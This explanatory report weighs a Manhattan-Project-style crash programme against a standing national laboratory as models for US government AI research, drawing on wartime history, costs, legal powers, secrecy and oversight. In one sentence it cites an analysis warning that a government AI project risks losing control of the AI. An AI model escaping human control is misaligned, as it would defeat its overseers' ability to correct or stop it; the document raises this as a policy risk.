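# Manhattan Project or national laboratory: which model fits US government AI research

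## What the question is and the terms it uses

The Manhattan Project was the secret programme in which the United States built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1946. A national laboratory is a permanent, federally funded research institution with a continuing mission. The Department of Energy has 17 of them, including Los Alamos in New Mexico, which began as part of the Manhattan Project. Since 2024, US officials, advisers and commentators have proposed one or the other as a model for government work on artificial intelligence (AI). The question is whether the US government, if it wants AI research of its own, should mount a crash programme or set up a permanent laboratory.

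The Manhattan Project model gets most of the attention. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) recounts that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to reach and acquire advanced AI, and that in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Plans under that name differ considerably. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, from the think tank CSIS, describes the commission's idea as a centralised, state-led effort to coordinate private companies. By July 2025, Wright's version included reviving nuclear power to run the computers. Calls for new Manhattan Projects also predate the AI debate. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) listed calls for such projects for cancer, solar power,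 cybersecurity and nutritional supplements, and objected that the name ought to mean more than a big government investment.

### What a crash programme is

A crash programme is a temporary state effort that spends heavily and pursues several routes at once to reach one defined result quickly. People who use the Manhattan Project analogy tend to remember the spending and forget the several routes. James Conant, a chemist who helped run the government's wartime science office, had to advise on the bomb when scientists disagreed about the best way to make the material for it. According to the Nuclear Museum, he could fund every method, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, or pick one and risk ending up with no bomb. Funding every method was the "crash" option. It is faster but wastes money, because some routes turn out worse and nobody knows beforehand which ones will.

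Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, worked in a similar way. The government backed several candidate vaccines in parallel and paid for factories before anyone knew which candidates would succeed. *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects* (LSE, 2023) credits the programme with largely reaching its goal, but notes that the country had no equivalent for diagnostics, treatments or contact tracing. This seems to be a general limit of crash programmes, which may achieve their goal but leave related problems unsolved.

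The choice of aim matters. The Congressional Research Service, which does research for Congress, compared the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon landings with federal energy research in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had a single clear goal, and the government was the customer for both. Energy research had several, sometimes conflicting goals (diverse supply, commercial viability and a cleaner environment), and its results had to sell to private buyers. The Manhattan Project and Apollo could therefore finish. Officials considered the bomb project's mission fulfilled when Japan surrendered, and in 1946 a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the government's atomic work.

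### What a standing laboratory is

A standing laboratory has no such end point. It keeps its staff and machines together while individual projects begin and end. The Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy* describes the department's 17 laboratories as places for research that serves a strong public purpose but does not suit universities or companies because of its scale, its equipment or the mix of disciplines it needs.

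Three terms describe how the government funds a national laboratory while someone else runs it. The sponsor is the federal agency that funds the laboratory and sets its objectives. Under a government-owned, contractor-operated arrangement, the government owns the site and equipment, while a university or company employs the staff and runs the laboratory. A federally funded research and development center, or FFRDC, is a privately run research body with a long-term contract to meet a federal agency's needs. All three terms apply to Los Alamos. The Department of Energy sponsors it, and it has FFRDC status. Its operator is a company called Triad National Security, according to a list compiled by the laboratory directors' council, NLDC (2021). Sixteen of the department's 17 laboratories are FFRDCs. The exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which the government operates itself.

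Government ownership and FFRDC status usually go together, but sources differ on this. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2021) called the centres government-owned, while the summary of the May 2026 edition calls them "dependent on federal support" and does not mention ownership. Section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, governs the centres and defines them by need, access and continuity. An FFRDC meets a special long-term research need that the agency's own staff and ordinary contractors cannot meet as effectively. It gets access to government data, staff and facilities, including sensitive material, beyond what an ordinary contractor would get.

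The sponsor uses a contractor mainly to help recruit and keep staff. Many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply to a contractor's employees, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the long relationship offers them some stability. A contract runs for up to five years, but the sponsor can renew it repeatedly. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has worked under the same contract since 1964. The sponsor can also replace the contractor without breaking up the laboratory.

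The country's 41 FFRDCs spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal year 2025, including about $4.1 billion at Los Alamos, according to *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*, from the federal statistics office NCSES. Some FFRDCs are study centres that write analyses for an agency and have no large machines, so a proposal for "an FFRDC for AI" could mean a building full of computers or a few dozen analysts.

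FFRDC status carries two restrictions. Under the federal rule, an FFRDC is not meant to use its privileged access to compete with the private sector. This could matter for AI, which companies already sell, though it hardly matters for warhead design, since no company sells warheads. The second restriction depends on the sponsor. Every year since 1993, Congress has barred the Department of Defense from founding new FFRDCs, according to the policy news service Legis1, so the choice of sponsor can decide whether a new centre is possible.

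### Los Alamos belongs to both

Los Alamos was one site of the Manhattan Project, though people sometimes contrast the two as if they were separate models. In early 1942 bomb research was scattered over half a dozen universities, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led it, concluded that only a special laboratory could coordinate the work. General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge of the whole project, agreed and quickly acquired the land, according to OSTI's history page *Los Alamos*. The other two main sites, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, made the uranium and plutonium and accounted for most of the cost. Los Alamos accounted for only 4% in Wellerstein's figures.

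After the war, the future of the Los Alamos laboratory was in doubt for a time. Groves thought the country needed more and better bombs, so he kept a core of the weapons staff and improved the housing, and the laboratory outlived the Manhattan Project, which had created it. The contrast is therefore between a temporary programme with one product and a permanent institution with a continuing mission. A government can have both, one inside the other or one after the other, as the United States did in the 1940s.

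The government can also use neither model. During the war, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran the atomic programme before the Army took over, mostly contracted with universities and companies and left the scientists to run their own work. *A New Endless Frontier*, by the policy group Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2026), describes this approach. A standing laboratory for AI does not have to be one of the 17 existing national laboratories. In *Debate*, Recht, Reinhardt and Cabana (2026) argue over whether those laboratories can reform themselves or whether science would do better with new institutions.

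### Frontier models and artificial general intelligence

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model loses that status when better ones appear. An atomic bomb built in 1945 was still an atomic bomb in 1950, but a government that trained one frontier model and then stopped would before long own an ordinary model.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at essentially all intellectual work, though definitions vary. Some proposals aim higher, at superintelligence. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses humans in every cognitive field, while *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher 2025) uses the word for systems that substantially surpass humanity in all strategically relevant activities. A project could meet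 the second definition without meeting the first, so whether it had succeeded could depend on the definition used. The Manhattan Project did not have this problem because a test could show whether the bomb worked.

A deeper disagreement is over whether AGI is a single thing that someone can reach first. An article in Lawfare describes the idea of AGI as a "wonder weapon" as dangerous and misguided, and as a leftover from the Manhattan Project framing. According to the article, AGI will be more like a general-purpose technology with many uses. If so, AI research is closer to the energy research in the Congressional Research Service's comparison, which has many goals and many private customers, than to the bomb. The Manhattan Project is the closer comparison if AGI gives decisive power to whoever gets it first.

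### Three tasks a government might want done

"Government AI research" can mean at least three jobs, and much of this debate is confused because people argue for one job using reasons that apply to another.

The most ambitious kind of government AI project would build frontier models. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted one in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected the leading AI companies to merge under government direction, more or less voluntarily, and Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. Barnett and Scher analyse a similar scenario, which they call the "US National Project", and advise against it because they think it carries a high risk of war and of losing control of the AI.

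A government can apply AI to science and defence without building the models itself. In August 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, joined the Genesis Mission, a programme led by the Department of Energy to speed up science with AI. NIST's share of the work runs through two centres, one for AI in manufacturing and one for AI in critical infrastructure such as power and water systems (NIST, 2026).

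Testing and studying models means finding out what they can do and how they fail, even when the tester neither built nor owns them. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this for the government. Outsiders can't easily judge how well federal testing works. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism that they had revealed very little about how they test the safety of frontier models.

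### Who does frontier research in late 2026

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop and own the frontier AI models, employ most of the specialists and control most of the computing power. Companies produced more than 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to a Stanford University count that Klosowski (2026) cites in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*. "Notable" is a wider class than "frontier", and the count is uncertain. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the US total for the year at 50, while Stanford HAI's web page *Research and Development* puts it at 59. Industry also produces more of the largest models than any other sector. Outsiders know less than they used to about how companies make them, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, dataset sizes or training duration of several of their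 largest systems. In the 1940s, by contrast, much of the scientific talent worked for the government. Its wartime science office had drawn 78% of the country's leading physicists into its work by October 1941, according to SCSP. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* describes an exercise in which forecasters discussed a government-run AI effort. Many doubted that direct management was feasible, because the talent is specialised and dispersed and private companies hold the lead.

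For now the government is mainly a customer. The Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 to bring commercial AI into military and intelligence work, according to the policy proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026). The government also helps academics get access to computers. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation announced an operations centre for its National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which will coordinate researchers' access to computing power, data and models.

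### Six conditions

The Congressional Research Service compared the programmes it studied by funding, perceived threat, clarity of goal and type of customer. Those criteria help show whether an analogy holds, but whether the US government could carry out a given plan depends on more practical matters, most of which are covered by six conditions. These conditions can conflict. According to Wellerstein, wartime secrecy kept Congress from examining the bomb project but failed to keep Soviet spies out.

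1. Ready science means that researchers already understand enough for extra money and staff to produce the result, with mostly engineering left to do.
2. Money and compute are the funds, chips, data centres and electricity that the work needs, including the training compute (the total arithmetic used to train a model, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP).
3. People are the specialists the work requires, on terms of pay and hiring that would bring them to a government project and keep them there.
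4. Secrecy is the ability to keep models and methods from rivals and thieves while the researchers can still do their jobs.
5. Legal authority is the set of laws and contracts that let the government spend the money, found the institution and, where a plan calls for it, direct private companies.
6. Oversight is the power of people outside the project, in Congress, the courts or an independent body, to learn what it is doing and to correct or stop it.

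## The Manhattan Project, 1942 to 1946: organisation, cost and legal powers

### From university research to an Army programme

The federal government first funded uranium research in February 1940, with $6,000. University scientists did most of the work at that stage, and private foundations paid for most of it, according to *The Manhattan Project*, the Department of Energy's official history (Gosling, 2010).

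Vannevar Bush, an engineer with good connections in Washington, thought the government should organise science for the coming war. In June 1940 he persuaded President Franklin Roosevelt to set up a committee for defence research. A year later Roosevelt created the Office of Scientific Research and Development, with Bush as its director, reporting directly to the president. Bush wanted to know whether uranium could produce a weapon in time to affect the war. Two reviews by the National Academy of Sciences in 1941 did not assure him that it could, but a British report that summer did. It estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs, would cause an enormous explosion, and that a bomb could be ready in about two years.

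Roosevelt committed himself to the bomb in steps. In October 1941 he told Bush to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to start production. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's 1945 account, Bush had concluded by December that the chance of a bomb during the war justified an "all out" effort.

Bush's office could run university laboratories, but unlike the Army Corps of Engineers, it had no experience of building factories. Bush also thought the armed forces could guard the secret better. In mid-1942 he put the Army in charge of engineering design, buying materials and choosing sites, and gave it $54 million, roughly 60% of the budget planned for 1943. His own office kept about $30 million for university research and pilot plants. In August the Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District, named after the location of its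 first headquarters in New York. According to Gosling, the scientists from then on played a supporting role in a construction enterprise.

The district's first commander, Colonel James Marshall, was cautious and delayed buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted immediately. On 17 September 1942 the Army gave charge of the whole project to Leslie Groves, who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. Within two days he had moved to acquire the site and obtained a higher priority for materials. A small Military Policy Committee, with members from the Army, the Navy and Bush's office, set policy. Groves acted as its executive officer, and very few people could overrule him.

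Work then began at the three main sites. Oak Ridge, where the uranium plants stood, covered 59,000 acres. Its planners expected a town of 13,000 people, but by September 1945 it had 75,000. The Army chose Hanford, the plutonium site, for its isolation, river water and hydroelectric power. Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943.

The project's leaders often made decisions before they had the evidence to support them. On 1 December 1942, Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building a plutonium plant. The next day, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, at a power of half a watt. Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants on 28 December.

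### Where the money and the people went

The project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service. Breakdowns by site usually stop at the end of 1945, when the total was $1.89 billion. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* and Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) give the same figures, which come from the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission.

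| Site or purpose | Cost to the end of 1945 (millions of dollars) | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oak Ridge, total | 1,188 | 63% |
| – K-25 gaseous diffusion plant | 512 | 27% |
| – Y-12 electromagnetic plant | 478 | 25% |
| – S-50 thermal diffusion plant | 16 | 1% |
| – Headquarters, utilities and laboratories | 183 | 10% |
| Hanford | 390 | 21% |
| Uranium and other special materials | 103 | 5% |
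| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford together took about 84% of the money. Nearly three-quarters of all spending falls under "plant", which Wellerstein takes to mean construction and other one-off costs. By his reading, the government paid mostly for a system that could produce bombs, and only incidentally for the first few bombs.

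Early estimates of the project's cost were too low. The Congressional Research Service cites an original estimate of $148 million for 1942 to 1944. Bush estimated $400 million when Roosevelt approved the expanded effort, and by December 1942 the planned cost had risen to $500 million. The project was still a modest part of war spending. By Brookings' figures, the country spent about three times as much on tanks.

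In its peak year the project took 0.4% of gross domestic product and 1% of federal spending. The Congressional Research Service dates that peak to 1946, but this looks like a mistake. The historian Stan Norris, replying to *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013), provided monthly accounts that show spending of $939 million in 1944 and $281 million in 1946.

The workforce also peaked in mid-1944, at 125,310 people. The project had to hire many more than that because so many quit or lost their jobs. Wellerstein estimates that it had hired about 485,000 people by August 1945. Construction at Hanford had an average monthly turnover of 20%, and workers complained of illness, bad conditions and bleak living quarters. Few of the people hired were scientists. In April 1945 about 79,000 people worked at Oak Ridge and 6,100 at Los Alamos, according to Groves (1945), in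 *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*.

The plants also used a great deal of electricity, though less than people often claim. Gosling writes that Oak Ridge used one-seventh of all the power produced in the country. Wellerstein thinks this is far too high and cites records that Cameron Reed found, which put the share closer to 0.9%.

The Manhattan Project was mostly an industrial programme to make fissile material, the uranium-235 and plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. A government that only gathered brilliant researchers in one place would have copied just the best-known 4% of the project. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that without scientists there would have been no bomb, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Germany is the best evidence for this. Wellerstein judges that German scientists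 were not very far behind in their understanding, but Germany never came close to a production programme.

### Several routes to one material

The methods that Conant had to fund or choose between were ways of making fissile material. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two are chemically identical, so engineers had to separate them by their slight difference in mass, and in 1942 they had three main ways to try:

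- **Gaseous diffusion.** Pumps force a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. The lighter atoms get through a little more easily, so the gas at the far end is richer in uranium-235.
- **Electromagnetic separation.** A magnet bends a stream of charged uranium atoms. The lighter ones follow a tighter curve and land in a separate collector.
- **The centrifuge.** A fast-spinning cylinder pushes the heavier atoms outwards, much as a cream separator does with milk.

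Plutonium offered a way to avoid this sorting. A reactor, which people then called a pile, turns some uranium-238 into plutonium. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can extract it from the uranium.

All four methods looked very difficult. A 1940 laboratory spectrometer would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram of uranium-235, and the plutonium chemists had to scale up their laboratory process about a billion times. On 23 May 1942 Conant and the section leaders in Bush's organisation compared the four methods, found that none was clearly ahead, and recommended developing all of them as fast as possible.

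In November Groves and his colleagues dropped the centrifuge because vibration kept breaking parts of the test model. They took the other three methods straight to full-scale production, skipping the pilot plants that manufacturers normally build first. Experts still disagreed about all three. A review committee under the chemical engineer Warren Lewis put gaseous diffusion first and doubted that the electromagnetic method could make a militarily useful amount, though it later did. Conant thought the electromagnetic method was the only one that might supply a bomb in 1944, but none of them did. DuPont's managers said that mass production of plutonium by 1945 was possible but unlikely, yet Hanford had made enough for a bomb by July of that year. If Groves had backed only the method favoured by the most convincing adviser, he could easily have picked badly.

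Groves later explained that the planners had expected at least one method to run into insurmountable difficulties, and several nearly did. At the electromagnetic plant, rust and sediment in the cooling oil shorted out the magnets, and in December 1943 Groves shut down the first production unit and sent the coils back to the manufacturer. The first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late. Construction of the gaseous diffusion plant began before anyone could make a satisfactory barrier, and in late summer 1943 the planners gave up on using it to produce fully enriched uranium.

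Thermal diffusion, which the government's uranium committee had dismissed in 1940, then proved useful. In this method, uranium-235 collects near the hot wall of a tall column that has one hot side and one cold side. The Navy had kept a small thermal diffusion project going. Oppenheimer wrote to Groves about the Navy's work in April 1944, and Groves gave a contractor ninety days to bring a plant with 2,142 columns into operation. In the end, the thermal and gaseous diffusion plants partly enriched the uranium, and the electromagnetic plant then completed the enrichment.

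The three uranium plants cost just over $1 billion and the plutonium plant at Hanford cost $390 million. Spending on both materials protected the project against the failure of either, and promised a much faster supply of bombs if both succeeded. As late as April 1945, Groves told Secretary of War Henry Stimson that his scientists had not yet solved the plutonium bomb's problems, and he based his plans on the uranium bomb. The uranium plants could be called a waste in hindsight, because the Army used plutonium in both the bomb it tested that July and the one it dropped on Nagasaki. Uranium alone would have supplied bombs slowly. Groves expected one uranium bomb around 1 August, a second before the end of the year and then one about every sixty days. Plutonium, if it worked, could supply a bomb every ten days from late August.

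Some of the project's backups were never needed. It spent $27 million on heavy water plants in case graphite, which slows the neutrons in a reactor, turned out not to work, but graphite did work.

### The companies

Private companies ran these plants for the Army. Poneman, a former deputy energy secretary, writes in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa* that Roosevelt brought in large industrial companies because the government lacked the technical and managerial capacity to succeed alone. DuPont ran Hanford, Union Carbide ran the gaseous diffusion plant and Tennessee Eastman ran the electromagnetic plant. Other firms, including General Electric and Westinghouse, supplied equipment.

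DuPont was reluctant because critics had accused it of profiteering in the First World War, and its managers did not want to face that charge again. Groves appealed to their patriotism and told them the project might affect the outcome of the war. DuPont agreed to work for its costs plus one dollar, promised to leave the bomb business after the war and offered the government all its patents. In return it demanded full charge of the plutonium work at Oak Ridge. These terms were remarkably good for the government, and DuPont probably found them easier to accept because it had no existing plutonium business to protect.

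The scientists in Chicago who had designed the first reactor resented the arrangement and complained that their laboratory was turning into a DuPont subsidiary. DuPont still listened to them on technical matters. Its engineers preferred to cool the Hanford reactors with helium, but in February 1943 DuPont's Crawford Greenewalt reluctantly concluded that the scientists' water-cooled design was better, and the company adopted it.

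### Materials, land, patents and money

Groves could build at this speed because wartime law gave him priority over almost everyone else. The Army described how this worked in a secret 36-volume history, which the Department of Energy has since made public, with some redactions, as the *Manhattan District History*.

A law of June 1940 allowed the president to put Army and Navy orders ahead of private ones. The War Production Board, which later ran this system, gave each war programme a priority rating, and manufacturers had to schedule their orders by it. A top rating for the whole bomb project would have attracted attention, so officials kept its general rating level with other war construction. But from 26 September 1942, the project could give individual orders the highest rating, AAA, whenever it needed to. The Manhattan District (1947) concluded in its volume on priorities that the project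 could not have succeeded without its priority. When copper for the magnets at Oak Ridge ran short, the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to use instead.

On 6 October 1942 the government petitioned a court to condemn 56,200 acres at Oak Ridge under the War Powers Act, and the court gave it immediate possession. The first owners received notice to leave on 15 November. An owner could withdraw most of the government's appraised price at once and still go to court for more. Many owners thought the appraisals were too low, and in the first trial, in May 1943, a jury awarded $22,000 for land that the War Department had valued at $15,000. A House subcommittee then heard complaints that the Army had coerced and underpaid people, and published ten recommendations. The Manhattan District (1947), in its volume on the Oak Ridge land, denied any knowing coercion and defended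 its appraisers. At Hanford the Army bought some of the land, leased some and controlled the rest through what the Manhattan District called "War Emergency Restriction Agreements".

The land dispute is the clearest case of outside oversight in the programme. Jurors and members of Congress could assess a farm's value without knowing why the Army wanted it.

Groves also held contracting powers under the wartime Executive Order 9001, which freed the War Department from many of the usual rules on contracts. The government also controlled inventions. By Wellerstein's count, project lawyers recorded 5,600 inventions and approved about 2,100 secret patent applications. In April 1945 Groves reported that, with a few exceptions, the United States and Britain would exclusively control the essential patents.

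The project was first paid for from special funds that Roosevelt could spend at his discretion. Later the Army drew on two budget headings that did not reveal the project's purpose, "Engineer Service, Army" and "Expediting Production of Equipment and Supplies". The Secretary of War discouraged questions from members of Congress. In February 1944, after more than a year of large-scale spending, congressional leaders gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls essentially a "blank check". Accounts differ on how much those leaders knew. Groves named seven members of Congress to whom Roosevelt had allowed the Army to disclose the project's general purpose, but the Congressional Research Service cites Groves himself, among others, for the claim that the leadership remained completely uninformed.

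### What secrecy did and did not achieve

The wartime argument for secrecy began with American officials' fear that they were behind Germany, where scientists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of the uranium atom, in 1938. Bush warned Roosevelt that defending a budget request before a congressional committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" of the work. Gosling calls secrecy "a blessing in disguise" because it also let Groves make decisions without much regard for ordinary politics. Groves received funding as long as the White House backed him.

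Wellerstein sees that freedom as the problem. With so few people informed, almost nobody outside the project could hold it to account. He argues that secrecy hid a fivefold cost overrun and a change of purpose. Roosevelt's government began the work because it feared a German bomb and wanted an American one as a deterrent. As spending mounted, the people in charge came to assume they would use the bomb whether or not the enemy had one, and their attention moved from Germany to Japan. When a group of scientists in Chicago tried to start a discussion about this, nobody in power took it seriously.

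Wellerstein's argument seems weaker on cost. Groves told Stimson that the work was too new for anyone to make reasonable estimates, so a fully informed Congress would probably have faced the same rising bills, though it would have had the chance to refuse them.

In his memorandum of 23 April 1945, Groves wrote that there no longer seemed to be any possibility of Germany using an atomic bomb in the war, and he set out a timetable for bombs against Japan. He also claimed that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". If so, many people who joined the project to beat Germany never learned what their superiors intended; otherwise, the aim changed without review by anyone outside a small circle. In either case, because of secrecy, almost everyone who might have questioned the aim did not know there was a question to raise.

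Secrecy protected the project poorly against spies. Groves knew by 1945 that Soviet espionage groups had been seeking information on the project since early 1943, and he assured Stimson that Army intelligence and the FBI were watching them carefully. According to Wellerstein, the Soviet Union nevertheless infiltrated the project deeply. It tested its own bomb in 1949. Wellerstein attributes Germany and Japan's ignorance of the project largely to their weak intelligence networks in the United States, which missed several prominent leaks. Secrecy did keep many of the project's own workers from knowing what they were making until they heard about Hiroshima on the radio.

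### The wartime programme under the six conditions

The programme was strongest on money and legal authority and weakest on oversight.

| Condition | What the project had | What it lacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ready science | A sound theory of fission and several plausible ways to make the material | A proven factory process when Roosevelt approved the plants |
| Money and compute (here, plants and power) | $2.2 billion, first call on scarce materials and large supplies of electricity | A reliable estimate of the cost |
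| People | Leading physicists, experienced industrial companies and 125,310 workers at the peak | A stable workforce, especially in construction |
| Secrecy | Concealment from the public, most of Congress and the Axis powers | Protection from Soviet spies |
| Legal authority | Wartime powers over materials, land and contracts, and control of patents | Permanence, since much of this authority depended on the war |
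| Oversight | A few senior officials, plus courts and a House subcommittee on land prices | Outside review of the project's cost, its purpose and the use of the bomb |

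## Los Alamos and the national laboratories since 1943

### Research behind a fence

Oppenheimer and two colleagues planned Los Alamos for about a hundred scientists and a somewhat larger total staff, on the site of a boys' school on an isolated mesa. The Army liked the site partly because it was hard to reach, and did not expect its isolation to cause much trouble for such a small project. By April 1945, about 6,100 people were there.

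At first the work was nearly all research. According to the Manhattan District's history of the laboratory, nobody could foresee many of the problems until the work was well under way, and physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers would have to solve them together. The Army normally protected a secret by telling each group only what it needed to know for its own part of the work. Many of the scientists had worked under that rule on other war projects and strongly opposed it, and Oppenheimer agreed with them.

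As a compromise, Los Alamos let its scientists talk freely inside the laboratory but guarded the outside more strictly than usual. One fence enclosed the town and another enclosed the laboratory within it. Oppenheimer, not the Army commander, was responsible for security policy, so no officer could decide which scientists could talk to each other. But a spy who got inside could learn a great deal. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came with the British mission, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union.

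The University of California employed the laboratory's staff and bought its supplies, at first under a letter of intent from Bush's office and from April 1943 under a contract with the Army. It ran many of its purchases through an office in Los Angeles, because an outsider who saw the orders might have worked out what the laboratory was doing. The university's role stayed secret until September 1945. Groves and Conant had expected to militarize the laboratory and offer the scientists commissions as officers once the dangerous work of assembling bombs began, but they dropped the plan because the civilian arrangement worked.

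Under the contract, the laboratory still had to follow government pay rules. For a time, nobody who earned more than $400 a month could get a raise, and the personnel office spent months arguing for exceptions. A housing shortage also limited how many people the laboratory could hire.

### The failure of the plutonium gun

A bomb has to bring enough fissile material together fast enough for a chain reaction to become an explosion. Los Alamos worked on two designs. In a gun design, a charge fires one piece of material into another. In an implosion design, explosives around a ball of material squeeze it until it is dense enough for the chain reaction.

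The gun looked simple and practical, so William "Deke" Parsons, the naval officer in charge of ordnance, gave implosion a low priority. The physicist Seth Neddermeyer tested it anyway but had trouble making the explosions symmetrical. According to the Department of Energy's history, the mathematician John von Neumann visited in late 1943 and suggested that a much faster implosion would be more symmetrical and need less material. The idea excited Oppenheimer, who assigned the explosives expert George Kistiakowsky to make it work.

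The plutonium gun was vulnerable to stray neutrons. If too many were present, the chain reaction would begin early and the two pieces of plutonium would melt before they came together. Some of these neutrons came from impurities, which the chemists worked hard to remove. They aimed for a level at which impurities would release only about three neutrons per minute in each gram of plutonium, and they worried about contamination from dust in the air and scuffings from the floor.

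But plutonium that has spent a long time in a reactor also contains plutonium-240, a heavier form that splits on its own and releases neutrons. Chemists cannot separate it out because it is the same element. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned of this, and in the summer of 1944 measurements on plutonium from the Oak Ridge reactor confirmed it. On 17 July the project's leaders stopped work on the plutonium gun. The plutonium from the Hanford plant could now be used in the war only if implosion worked, which looked unlikely at the time.

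Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory within weeks. He created one division to study the physics of implosion and another, under Kistiakowsky, to develop the explosives, and staffed both largely with groups from the existing physics and ordnance divisions. The theorists assigned their groups to advise particular experimental groups and sat in on their meetings. Chemists and physicists who had been working on the plutonium gun moved to implosion, and recruiters brought in more people from Chicago and Oak Ridge. Work on the uranium gun, which had turned out to be relatively easy, continued as before.

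The management changed too. By mid-1944 the single governing board, which handled both administration and technical policy, had too much to do, so Oppenheimer replaced it with an administrative board and a technical board. The technical board couldn't keep up either, and it stopped meeting as specialised committees took over its work, though it was never dissolved. One of these committees, the "Cowpuncher" Committee, was meant to "ride herd on" implosion. The Army tested an implosion bomb on 16 July 1945, one day short of a year after the decision to abandon the plutonium gun.

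A production plan could not have done this. Groves dealt with uncertainty by paying for several kinds of factory, which works when planners can list the possible methods in advance and build a plant for each. But Hanford could only make plutonium, so more money for it would not have solved the problem of setting off the bomb. Scientists, unlike a factory, can switch to a different problem in a few weeks. It also helped that someone at Los Alamos had kept working on the unfashionable design, and that the people who now needed to work together were already at the same site and free to talk.

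Los Alamos's quick change of direction in July 1944 is weaker evidence for a standing laboratory than it might seem. The laboratory was little more than a year old and had one goal, a deadline, the money of the crash programme it belonged to, and a director who could break up whole divisions. Even so, by April 1945 it had run short of time and had to settle on one implosion design, leaving a team at the California Institute of Technology to work on a backup. A laboratory with decades-old programmes and many paying customers would probably find it much harder to change direction so quickly.

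### From a wartime site to a permanent system

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the government's atomic work under a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over from the Army at the start of 1947. The act also kept nearly all fissile material in government hands. Los Alamos changed less, since the University of California continued to run it under a contract with the same number as the wartime one. In the 1970s the commission's laboratories passed to the Energy Research and Development Administration and then to the new Department of Energy.

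People often trace government support for science to a different source, Vannevar Bush's July 1945 report *Science, The Endless Frontier*. Bush wanted the government to fund research at universities and other institutions that it did not run. According to SCSP, he asked for funding that would stay stable for years and for the institutions to control their own staff and methods. He proposed a National Research Foundation with a budget of $33.5 million in its first year and $122.5 million in its fifth. Senator Harley Kilgore wanted such a foundation to answer to political authority, while Bush wanted scientists to run it. President Truman vetoed the first bill in 1947, and Congress did not create the National Science Foundation until 1950.

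Bush's report was therefore not a plan for laboratories like Los Alamos. The national laboratories resemble his proposal in their long-term funding and their use of managers outside the civil service, but the government owns almost everything in them.

Some research needed machines that no university could pay for. In *Q&A with Jason Pruet* (Dickman, 2025), Pruet, who directs the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos, says the laboratory's leaders thought after the war that security and science both depended on studying energetic particles and nuclear reactions. They needed the universities' help, so the Atomic Energy Commission paid for giant facilities such as the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center. Shared facilities give a laboratory a use unrelated to finishing a product. The laboratories now receive more than 45,000 visiting scientists, students and other users a year, according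 to the Department of Energy's *DOE Laboratory DEI and Workforce Demographics*.

Weapons research expanded through competition between laboratories. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a hydrogen bomb at a planning conference in 1942, and Los Alamos kept a small group working on it during the war. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, Teller and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the University of California's Radiation Laboratory, argued that Los Alamos was moving too slowly and that the country needed a second weapons laboratory. The Atomic Energy Commission opened one at Livermore, California, in September 1952.

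Los Alamos exploded the first full-scale hydrogen device two months after Livermore opened, and Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, failed. The rivalry became more useful later, because each laboratory had people who could check the other's designs. The University of California ran both, so they competed as groups of scientists, not as contractors. Funding a second laboratory resembles the way a crash programme pursues several routes at once, except that the government has paid for Livermore for more than seventy years.

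### How the government runs a laboratory now

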